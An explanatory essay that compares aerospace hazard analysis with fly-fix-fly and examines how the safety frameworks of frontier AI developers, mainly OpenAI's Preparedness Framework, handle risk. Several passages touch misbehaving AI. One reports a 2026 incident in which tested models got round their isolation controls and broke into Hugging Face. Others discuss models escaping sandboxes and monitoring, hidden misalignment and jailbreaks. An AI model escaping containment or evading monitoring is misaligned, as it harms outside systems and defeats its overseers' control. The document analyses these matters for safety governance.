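# Whether frontier AI developers practise fly-fix-fly or proactive hazard analysis

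## What is fly-fix-fly, and what is hazard analysis?

Fly-fix-fly means making a machine safer by operating it, repairing the faults that appear, and operating it again. Hazard analysis begins while engineers are still designing the machine. They search systematically for the states in which it could lead to harm, the causes of those states, and the constraints that would prevent them. Both terms come from aerospace engineering and are now used in a debate about artificial intelligence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI train some of the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies say that they use tests and safety policies to anticipate harms that have not happened yet. Critics reply that the companies mostly set their policies in response to events, and so in practice rely on fly-fix-fly. Judging between these claims requires a fairly exact understanding of both practices,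 which we can get from the history of aircraft and missiles.

### From aircraft to missiles

Early aviation improved by trial and error. Engineers designed an aircraft with the best knowledge they had, pilots flew it until a problem showed up or it crashed, and the engineers fixed the problem and had it flown again. O'Reilly's *The History of System Safety*, a textbook chapter, says this worked best with aircraft that flew low and slowly. In *Safety III*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2020) points out that experiment is the only way to learn about a technology before anyone has worked out the science behind it, and people were flying before they had a developed theory of aerodynamics.

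Fly-fix-fly was more organised than its name suggests. Investigators worked out what caused an accident, engineers acted to prevent another with the same causes, and the lessons eventually went into standards, codes of practice and regulations. Leveson grants that this reduced repeat accidents from the same causes. But each new kind of accident had to happen once before anyone dealt with it.

Under fly-fix-fly, the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, and 8,547 people died in them, including 3,822 pilots. The Air Force blamed most of these accidents on the pilots, but some aeronautical engineers had long doubted such explanations. William Stieglitz argued in a 1946 paper that "safety must be designed and built into airplanes" just as performance is, and that a manufacturer needed a safety group as much as it needed an aerodynamics group. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air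 Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) quotes the paper and repeats Stieglitz's caution that when an accident does not occur, nobody can prove that a particular design feature prevented it.

In the 1950s the Air Force was in a hurry to build the Atlas and Titan intercontinental missiles, so it constructed them and their silos while still testing the missiles and training the crews. It expected to pay for many modifications afterwards and thought the time saved was worth the money. Leveson recounts in *An Introduction to System Safety* that each designer was responsible for one component or subsystem, so problems where these parts connected went unnoticed until it was too late. Within eighteen months of the fleet of 71 Atlas F missiles becoming operational, four had blown up in their silos during operational testing. There were no pilots to blame, and investigators traced a large share of the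 early losses to deficiencies in design, operations and management. Repairing the deficiencies would have cost so much that the government retired the whole weapon system after less than two years of service, though its designers had meant it to last at least ten.

The first reason for giving up fly-fix-fly was that the fixes came too late and were too expensive. The second reason came from nuclear weapons, where nobody could accept an accident as the way to find out what needed fixing. This second reason can apply without the first, because a system may be cheap to repair even though its first serious accident would be intolerable.

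### The Air Force's answer

In July 1960 the Air Force's Ballistic Missile Division opened an office for system safety, the discipline that grew up around hazard analysis. The division then published BSD Exhibit 62-41, the first safety specification for an entire system. (The Air Force handbook dates it to both April 1960 and April 1962, and the exhibit's number fits 1962.) It required contractors to analyse and classify hazards systematically, and to reduce them, in order of preference, through design, safety devices, warnings and special procedures. In the autumn of 1962 the director of the Minuteman missile programme made system safety a contract deliverable. A September 1963 specification extended the approach to aircraft, space and electronic systems.

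Its successor, MIL-STD-882, applied to all the armed services, and the Department of Defense still uses it. Secondary accounts are inconsistent about the editions. Lewis and Haug's *The System Safety Handbook*, for instance, labels the 1969 document MIL-STD-882B in one place and MIL-STD-882 in another. The original is dated 15 July 1969, according to the cover of the first revision, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977). That revision introduced levels of probability and the formal acceptance of risk. A 1984 edition was the first to treat software in some detail. The current edition, MIL-STD-882E, dates from May 2012, and the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) incorporates a change to it.

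It is hard to establish whether all this made aircraft safer. The Air Force handbook describes cases in which safety engineers found a hazard before it caused an accident. In one, an engineer working on the PAVE LOW helicopter discovered that a loss of voltage in a radar circuit would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot. He checked two other aircraft types that used the same system, and the Air Force quickly barred all of them from certain low-level missions until it had corrected the fault. The handbook also compares two Navy fighters with similar missions. The F-4, which had no formal system safety programme, had 9.52 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flight hours through 1981, while the F-14, whose airframe had one, had 5.77. The handbook says this proves nothing, because the aircraft also differed in technology, contractors and operating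 conditions. The F-14 still needed 66 safety changes between 1973 and 1982, at a cost of at least $110 million, even though its programme analysed hazards from the start.

### The steps, with one example

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the current edition before its later change, describes a process that starts with a written plan and continues through managing risk after the system enters service. A steam boiler for a hospital laundry can illustrate the process. The example and its ratings are invented, but Leveson describes most of the safeguards.

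**Losses.** The engineers first agree on what they are unwilling to lose. For the laundry, this means the lives and health of staff and patients, the building, and perhaps the supply of clean linen, since safety engineers often count a failed mission as a loss. The Department of Defense's standard mainly covers unintended harm, while a definition published by INCOSE, the international society of systems engineers, also includes intentional losses. The broader definition is more useful for any system that somebody might misuse on purpose.

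**Hazards.** A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions in its surroundings. The 1977 edition of the standard gives the example of fuel, which is not a hazard in itself but becomes one when it is somewhere it should not be. Engineers focus on hazards because they cannot control everything that turns a hazard into a loss. In Leveson's example, the designer of a chemical plant cannot control the wind or who is standing downwind, but can affect whether the chemical escapes. In the laundry, steam under pressure is normal, and the hazard is pressure greater than the boiler's shell can hold.

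**Causes.** Next the engineers work out how the boiler could get into that state. The burner might keep firing while the relief valve is stuck shut. A fitter might shut off every relief valve at once during maintenance. The water might run too low to carry heat away from the metal, which would then weaken. Or corrosion might thin the shell until it bursts at a pressure too low to open even a working relief valve.

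Leveson emphasises cases like the last one. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander because of how the sensors on the landing legs interacted with the software that shut down the descent engines. Each component worked as specified, so a search for broken parts would have missed the problem. Engineers have several methods for finding causes. Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event and works down through the combinations of events that could produce it. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer method, looks for unsafe control actions across people, software and organisations.

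**Severity and likelihood.** The standard sorts possible accidents into four grades of severity. "Catastrophic" covers any death, and also any monetary loss of $10 million or more. It sorts likelihood into five levels, with a sixth for hazards that the designers have removed altogether. Each combination has a risk level:

| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
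| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A boiler burst can kill, so its severity is catastrophic. If the only protection is a pressure gauge and an attendant, the engineers might rate the likelihood of a burst as "occasional", meaning likely to occur sometime in the boiler's life. Combined with the catastrophic severity, that rating makes the risk High.

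Likelihood is the most contested part of the procedure. Leveson argues that designers rarely have numbers for it when they could use them, and that factors that can be counted tend to get too much weight. The Department of Defense concedes some of this. The 1977 edition of its standard says that severity alone is generally enough during early design. The 2012 edition says that the probability of a software failure cannot be based on historical data. It instead uses a measure of how much control the software has over dangerous equipment, so hazard analysis can proceed without a failure rate. The programme must do more analysis and testing as the software's control increases and as the possible accident gets worse.

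A **risk acceptance criterion** is a level of risk, fixed before the results are known, above which the system may not operate. The hospital decides not to fire a boiler whose risk is above Medium. It has to decide this first, because people who choose a limit after seeing the result can always choose one that the result meets. The American military standard is looser than the hospital's rule, because an official with enough authority can accept a High risk, provided the acceptance is on the record. The standard fixes the matrix in advance and requires the proper authority to accept the remaining risk before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the users must also formally agree.

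**Controls.** Engineers choose safeguards in an order of precedence, starting with the most effective. The first choice is to eliminate the hazard by choosing another design. The laundry could wash with hot water from an open tank, which cannot build up pressure. If its presses need steam, the designers reduce the risk by giving the boiler a lower working pressure and a thicker shell. Next, they add engineered devices. Relief valves let out excess steam, and an interlock stops anyone from closing all the valves at once. A fusible plug melts and lets the steam escape if the water drops low enough to expose it. Warnings, such as a low-water alarm, rank below these devices, and signs, procedures and training rank last.

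The measures at the bottom depend on somebody noticing a problem and responding correctly, and the standard advises against relying on them alone where an accident could be catastrophic or critical. Leveson estimates that engineers make 70 to 90 percent of safety-related design decisions in the early, conceptual phase, so a safety team that arrives later will mostly be adding devices and writing procedures.

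The engineers then rate the boiler again. With the relief valves and the interlock, they judge a burst "remote", which still makes the risk Serious, so the hospital is not allowed to run it. With the lower pressure, the thicker shell and the plug as well, they judge it "improbable", and the risk falls to Medium. They have to back this up, since in the standard, "improbable" generally means less than one chance in a million. They pressure-test the shell, check that the valves open where they should, and drain a test boiler to see whether the plug melts. The responsible official then signs to accept the remaining risk.

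**Tracking.** The engineers enter the hazard, its causes, the safeguards, the test results and the signature in a log, which stays open for as long as the boiler is in use. Years later, an inspector at another laundry finds a boiler of the same make with a badly corroded shell. The hospital reopens its entry and rates the likelihood again. Somebody then has to accept the new risk or take the boiler out of service.

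An owner who practised fly-fix-fly could end up with the same boiler. He would install a boiler with a gauge, run it until it burst, and fit a plug to the replacement. Somebody who saw only the finished boiler could not tell which owner had built it without knowing when and why the plug was added.

### Learning from accidents

Engineers who analyse hazards also investigate accidents. Leveson wrote *Safety III* largely to rebut the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who had described current safety practice as reacting to things that have already gone wrong. She answers that nearly every industry investigates its accidents and would be irresponsible not to, but that she knows of none that relies on investigation alone or ranks it above prevention. Under the military standard, engineers also consult accident data when they look for hazards, and help investigate serious accidents once the system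 is in service. A practice is fly-fix-fly if it depends on failures as the main way of finding hazards, not merely because it learns from them.

A safety programme can begin after an accident and still practise hazard analysis. System safety itself developed in response to missile explosions, and NASA built up its own programme after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. The US Navy created SUBSAFE, which guards against the flooding of submarines, after it lost the USS *Thresher* in 1963. Until then it had been losing a submarine in peacetime every two or three years, and by 2020 it had lost none that was in the programme. Although an accident prompted SUBSAFE, the Navy went on to analyse, audit and certify against flooding in general, rather than only repairing whatever had failed on the *Thresher*.

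### Four terms from AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer trains it on very large amounts of data instead of programming its behaviour line by line, so the developer discovers many of its abilities by testing the finished model.

A capability threshold is a level of AI model ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. For example, a threshold might be the ability to give a person with little training substantial help in making a biological weapon. Developers publish their thresholds in documents called frontier safety frameworks.

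A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Evaluators may, for example, check whether a model can break into a simulated company network. Developers use the results to judge whether a model has reached a threshold.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the laundry boiler, it would support the claim "safe to run at this pressure in this building" with the list of causes, the safeguard against each, and the test results.

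### Five tests

Like the plug in the boiler, an AI safeguard can come from either practice. Five questions about its history help to tell which.

1. Did the developer name the hazard before it occurred? A dated document that describes the state and the harm it could lead to is good evidence. A general warning that AI may be dangerous is not, just as "boilers can explode" would not have helped the laundry.

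2. Did the safeguard come from an analysis of causes? The fusible plug is there because somebody worked out what happens when the water runs low. A developer may also adopt a safeguard because competitors have it or because it was easy to add. It may work, but nobody can say which paths to harm it leaves open.

3. Did the developer fix acceptable risk beforehand? This takes a limit that the developer wrote down before the results came in and did not move afterwards.

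4. Did the analysis change the design, or only the release? Changing what a model learns, or which systems it can reach, alters the design. Postponing a launch or limiting who may use a finished model can prevent harm too, but it leaves the hazard where it was.

5. Did an event trigger the change? A yes needs care, given how SUBSAFE began. It points to fly-fix-fly most clearly when the event revealed a hazard that nobody had analysed, and when the developer then repaired that one fault and carried on. If the developer had already described the hazard and did nothing until the event, the analysis existed but did not govern what the developer did.

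## What do frontier developers say they do?

Several of these tests depend on what a developer had put in writing, and when. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all published frontier safety frameworks. In most of them, the company describes a dangerous ability before any of its models has it, tests new models for it, and strengthens its safeguards when a model acquires it. OpenAI also says that it learns about safety by releasing models and seeing how people use them, which sounds much more like fly-fix-fly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made similar but milder statements.

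### The current documents

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy is voluntary, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it introduced version 3.0 in February. Much of it concerns the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals with target dates, and Risk Reports, which assess the danger from models the company already has. Anthropic keeps both up to date. The policy also provides for outside review of the Risk Reports, recommends safety measures for the whole industry, and includes an appendix with commitments related to competitors.

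The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates the method. One part covers misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic describes the threat model and specific pathways to harm, then defends eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also lists ways it could be wrong, for example that models might recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons.

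OpenAI has two frameworks. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, sets out the company's approach to the most serious risks. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows that in September the company was still using the 2025 definitions to classify a new model, GPT-6 Astra.

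The other document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. On publishing it on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold for harm. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

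Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It sets thresholds called critical capability levels, one of which covers help with high-impact cyberattacks. Evaluators look for early warnings that a model is approaching a level. If a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before general release.

xAI took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, which puts numbers on acceptable behaviour. An xAI model may answer fewer than one in twenty of a set of forbidden requests, and must lie in fewer than half of the cases in an honesty test called MASK. Outsiders can at least check limits like these, though one lie in two is a generous allowance.

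### Following cyberattack through OpenAI's rules

OpenAI describes its handling of cyberattack in enough detail to follow from beginning to end. It first decides which AI abilities to track closely. The Preparedness Framework requires that an ability be measurable and have a plausible path to severe harm. The harm must also be one that people could not already cause without frontier AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI currently tracks three areas: cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research.

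OpenAI writes a threat model for each risk area. In cybersecurity, its main concern is that a capable model could remove the bottlenecks that currently limit attackers, who could then automate familiar kinds of attack and launch many more of them. OpenAI also worries that a model that could hack and work for long periods without direction might get past the sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and monitoring OpenAI uses to constrain it. OpenAI would then struggle to track any other risk from the model.

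The thresholds come from the threat model. A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice.

A model is Critical if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against a wide range of well-defended critical systems. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

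OpenAI's High and Critical levels differ partly in scale, but OpenAI also has a general rule for telling them apart. High abilities significantly increase existing dangers, while Critical abilities create a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". Of the three cyber tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework, Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the wording for High and Critical, and Tier 1 covers models that offer little more than public information or help with known methods of attack.

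OpenAI then evaluates a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best supporting software available. Evaluators run automated tests, and the company decides in advance which scores would suggest the model has reached a threshold. If they need more evidence, they can bring in human experts or outside evaluators. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because somebody may later find a better way to draw them out.

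The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the scores and makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment", so the scores alone do not determine the classification. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out, but the process also allows it to treat a model as under the threshold despite the same uncertainty.

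If the model is over a threshold, OpenAI staff list the plausible ways the proposed release could lead to severe harm. They choose safeguards for each, then decide how to measure the safeguards' effectiveness and how effective they have to be. For cyberattacks, they consider both a malicious user and a model that attacks on its own initiative. To stop a malicious user, the company might train the model to refuse, monitor requests, or restrict access to customers it trusts. To stop the model itself, the company might cut off the model's access to the internet and passwords, or have another AI system watch for harmful actions.

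OpenAI requires its safeguards together to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but sets no numerical threshold. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether they do, and recommends releasing the model, testing it further or adding safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees this process, and the board can reverse a decision.

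Outside experts can give opinions, but nobody outside the company has to agree before it accepts a risk. The American military standard is stricter here because it gives users a formal say over the higher risks.

OpenAI also allows itself to adjust the safeguards it requires, even if its own model has not changed, when a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor.

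### Duties before release and during development

For a High model, most of the duties concern release. For a Critical one, they begin while the model is still in development, whether or not OpenAI ever means to release it. The 2025 framework sets these duties for cybersecurity:

| Stage | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Security controls to protect the model | Stop further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level, then apply them |
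| Large-scale use inside OpenAI | Safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, regardless of any plan to release |
| Before release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk |

The instruction to stop is the strongest in the framework. But OpenAI can lift it by writing a standard and meeting it, and the framework gives little indication of what that standard would be. In 2025 the company had no Critical models and said it expected to update the framework before it had one.

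OpenAI has since added requirements that apply during development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) requires stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model. It also requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores for the results. For Astra, it requires monitoring of all tool use.

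OpenAI's monitoring system pages staff when it finds a likely breach of an important security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored. Before August, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered most dangerous, such as its largest training runs, and left some training and other work with tools unmonitored.

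OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that by the time the company released Astra in September, it had also introduced an alignment test that could block the model from internal use. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to codify this. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's safeguards into three stages: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

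### The claim to plan ahead

OpenAI says it worked out its response before it needed one. It first published the Preparedness Framework in December 2023. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes that date as "well before models approached" the levels of ability the company was seeing by August 2026. OpenAI says there that it wanted a guide for recognising progress and for planning what it would do as these abilities emerged.

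The 2025 version of the framework supports at least part of this. OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards, but it still defined High and Critical abilities. In a footnote, OpenAI called past releases an important source of information about existing risks, but said that for new and severe risks it may need significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized".

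In December 2025, OpenAI similarly said that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'high'" levels in cybersecurity, as Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into practice systems, had risen from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity two months after the statement.

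OpenAI defined the danger in advance, publishing its definition of Critical more than a year before applying it to Astra, but it had not published the safeguards it would use in response. When it concluded in August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical model, it still had not released the update it had expected to make first, and it worked out the safeguards over the following weeks.

Anthropic's clearest example of planning ahead is its goal, set on 19 February 2026, of building an internal method for testing its safeguards that would find at least as much as all its outside testers combined. The safeguards are classifiers, automatic filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic tests them partly by paying outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company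 expected that it might later face more sophisticated attackers than these tests could imitate, including state-backed teams.

Anthropic says that it met the goal on 6 October 2026, before the deadline of 1 January 2027. The company was planning for an attacker who had not yet appeared, and it could measure the result. However, the goal was a research target that Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of reaching.

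Anthropic also says it is willing to hold models back. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers will do so "when something looks wrong". In the same essay, he announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

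### Learning by releasing

OpenAI calls its other doctrine iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages in order to learn from their use and correct them. *How we think about safety and alignment*, an undated statement of OpenAI's principles, gives the fullest account. In it, OpenAI says it used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single jump. It thought the only way to prepare for that was to treat existing systems with more caution than they seemed to need, and it gives this as the reason it initially withheld GPT-2. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and says that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because it can learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

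OpenAI says it releases models gradually because people use and misuse them in ways that laboratory testing would not reveal, and what it learns guides its research on the next safeguards. It says gradual release also gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit from the technology sooner. OpenAI doubts that anybody could predict every problem from theory, and says it prefers to take small steps and keep measuring instead of "working backward from hypothetical end states".

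That is close to a rejection of how safety engineers reason, since a fault tree starts from exactly such an end state.

Yet elsewhere in the same statement OpenAI says that the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize", and that it tries to develop protections for dangers that are not yet causing harm. It says it uses the Preparedness Framework to guide hard trade-offs between capability and risk. It also accepts that some future model may be too dangerous to release normally. In that case it might test the model in a secure setting, give it only to trusted users, or release something the model had produced.

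OpenAI recommends the same gradual method to governments. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that they agree on some safeguards now, learn from experience, and strengthen the rules as AI becomes more capable.

Anthropic says the governance of AI risk should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". This doctrine is weaker than OpenAI's because it concerns revising the rules and does not present release as a way of finding hazards. Anthropic does use experience as evidence, however. Its August Risk Report argues, among other things, that its record with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment in the current ones unlikely. Google DeepMind introduced its framework in 2024 as exploratory and said it expected to change the framework considerably as it learned from using it.

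### Where the two doctrines fit together, and where they conflict

OpenAI's conditions for tracking an ability divide the work sensibly. The company plans in advance for harms that would be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It can learn about other harms in use, where a mistake does limited damage and the company can correct it. Engineers gave up fly-fix-fly for nuclear weapons, but not for every household appliance, for much the same reason.

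Political persuasion is an example of this division. OpenAI removed it from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. The company now addresses it through rules for model behaviour, bans on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations.

The Frontier Governance Framework's procedure for problems that appear in use is much like early aviation's response to crashes. Staff investigate the incident, look for its root cause, carry out a longer-term fix, and may write up the lessons.

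OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, among the systemic risks it covers. But OpenAI says that monitoring after release may be a better way to deal with this risk than evaluating models beforehand, and describes its approach as exploratory. There is a reasonable argument for this, since the damage from an influence campaign depends on who runs it and how far it spreads, and testing the model alone cannot show either. But it means OpenAI expects to discover some manipulation only after it has started.

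OpenAI's rules for severe harm also allow for learning from use. They list "iterated deployment to wider user groups", with careful monitoring for abuse, as a possible safeguard against malicious users. OpenAI may judge its defences partly by the jailbreaks that people found in earlier releases and how quickly staff fixed them. Releasing a model to a few trusted users first limits the damage from a mistake. But OpenAI tracks the abilities covered by these rules because the first successful attack could be a catastrophe, and a quick repair would then come too late.

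A deeper conflict concerns how smoothly AI improves. Iterative deployment works if each model is similar enough to the previous one for the same lessons to apply. OpenAI itself calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Its definition of Critical describes a threat without a ready precedent, where those lessons would help least. Usefulness could grow steadily while a particular danger appeared quite suddenly, for example when a model that used to find isolated flaws became able to combine them into a complete attack.

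Some of the danger also arises before release. In 2026, models in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that it could test their full abilities, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Iterative deployment does little to address this danger because it relies on what a company learns after release. The isolation and monitoring rules that OpenAI announced in August apply before release.

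## Are capability thresholds and dangerous-capability tests a hazard analysis?

Capability thresholds and dangerous-capability tests cover part of a hazard analysis. Developers identify a way a model could cause severe harm, then test whether it has the ability required. But the model's ability is only one contributor to a hazard. Knowing it is like knowing how much heat the laundry boiler's burner can produce. The engineers would also need to know about the valves, the water supply, the fitter, and how long somebody takes to respond to the alarm.

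The Department of Defense lists eight elements of system safety, and frontier developers have published something on each of them:

| Element of system safety | What frontier developers have | What is weak or missing in public |
|---|---|---|
| Document the approach | A frontier safety framework | Reasons for including some risks and leaving out others |
| Identify hazards | Threat models for a few areas of risk | A systematic search for other hazards, and for causes outside the model |
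| Assess the risk | Tests of the model's ability | The likelihood of harm |
| Identify ways to mitigate it | Lists of safeguards for each threshold | Detail for the highest thresholds |
| Reduce the risk | Refusal training, classifiers, isolation, monitoring, restricted access | Designs that remove the hazard |
| Verify the reduction | Attempts by testers to defeat the safeguards | A stated level of protection that the safeguards must reach |
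| Accept the remaining risk | A decision by the company's leaders | A limit on risk, fixed beforehand |
| Manage risk throughout the system's life | Repeated tests, monitoring, revised frameworks | A log linking each hazard to its causes, safeguards and tests |

### Looking for hazards

Threat models come closest to hazard identification. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, likens a threat model to what an international safety standard calls a hazardous event. For example, a novice might make a pathogen with a model's help. Such a threat model describes one way for things to go wrong, but engineers who analyse hazards must also look for the others, and they need a method for identifying where they have not looked.

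AI companies and research institutions usually search for risks by writing threat models and compiling taxonomies, which are lists of risks sorted by category, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). A taxonomy helps people remember risks that are already listed, but does little to help them find new ones.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, noted that developers' frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but gave no detailed account of a structured method. To see whether structure would improve coverage, he applied STPA to a scenario for which other researchers had sketched a safety case. He found technical, human, organisational and operational causes of harm that the sketch had not spelled out. For example, staff might notice a problem but delay shutting the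 system down because of commercial pressure to finish their research.

The researchers had not meant their sketch to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might find the same causes. His result supports using some structured method, but it is weaker evidence for STPA in particular and no evidence about companies' unpublished analyses.

OpenAI has since described its practice differently. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI says it has "a variety of structured processes" for identifying systemic risks and for developing scenarios and threat models. "Structured" could describe a workshop with an agenda or a method as systematic as STPA. In STPA, analysts ask the same questions about every instruction that passes between the parts of a system, so anyone who reads the analysis can see which questions they skipped.

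### How the frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues, then at SaferAI, graded what twelve companies had committed to in writing. They scored each company's framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0 for anything it did not mention, and 50 percent for a fairly structured treatment with important gaps. Promises that a company "may" do something scored lower than firm ones. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed it for consistency.

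| | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of twelve companies | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

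The last row shows what a company would score if it matched the best framework on each criterion.

These grades measure documents, so a company with good habits but a short framework would score badly. A company could also score well for describing a process that does not work. The benchmark is strict because it comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, and the researchers call it aspirational. Some of the grades are also out of date. Anthropic's is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since replaced. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The gap between 18 and 54 percent is more informative than either number, because it consists of commitments that at least one competitor had put in writing.

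Nine of the twelve companies monitored between two and four areas of risk, and most did not explain their choice. OpenAI scored highest for classifying known risks, at 63 percent. xAI did poorly overall but published a five-step account of how somebody might use AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon. The researchers considered this the best published example of risk modelling, which means tracing the steps from a model to a harm. No company gave a likelihood or severity for any scenario it modelled. None committed to updating its risk models with the findings of red-teamers, who attack a system to discover its weaknesses.

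Every company scored 10 percent or less for its plans to discover unfamiliar kinds of risk. OpenAI's low score is surprising because OpenAI promised in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, to "continually run a process" for identifying unknown categories of catastrophic risk. Two years later, graders gave the current version almost no credit for such a commitment. OpenAI may well have kept running the process, but a safety engineer would expect the search for new hazards to be among the last things dropped from a plan, since every later step depends on it.

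### From ability to risk

A model evaluation does not directly measure the severity or likelihood of a harm. Two models with the same score on a hacking test would pose very different risks if one company let anybody use its model anonymously and the other ran its model for twenty vetted customers on computers with no outside connection.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) also make this point in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a paper from an Oxford institute. They reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, compared it with international standards, and concluded that frontier developers use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk. This proxy captures the possibility of harm but often neglects the model's context, such as who might attack and with what resources. It also makes safeguards harder to justify, because nobody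 has tied the safeguards to a particular accident. Three of the 29 authors work at SaferAI, and two of those three also did the gradings, so the agreement between the two papers is not fully independent.

Tests can be misleading even about ability. Ziosi and colleagues note that evaluators may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than its later users will have, and that small changes in wording can alter the results. Engineers deal with this uncertainty by adding a safety margin. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should include one that allows for weak testing, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that fail. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave it out. OpenAI recognises the problem by treating its test results as a lower bound, but a company also has to decide how far above that bound the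 model's actual ability might be.

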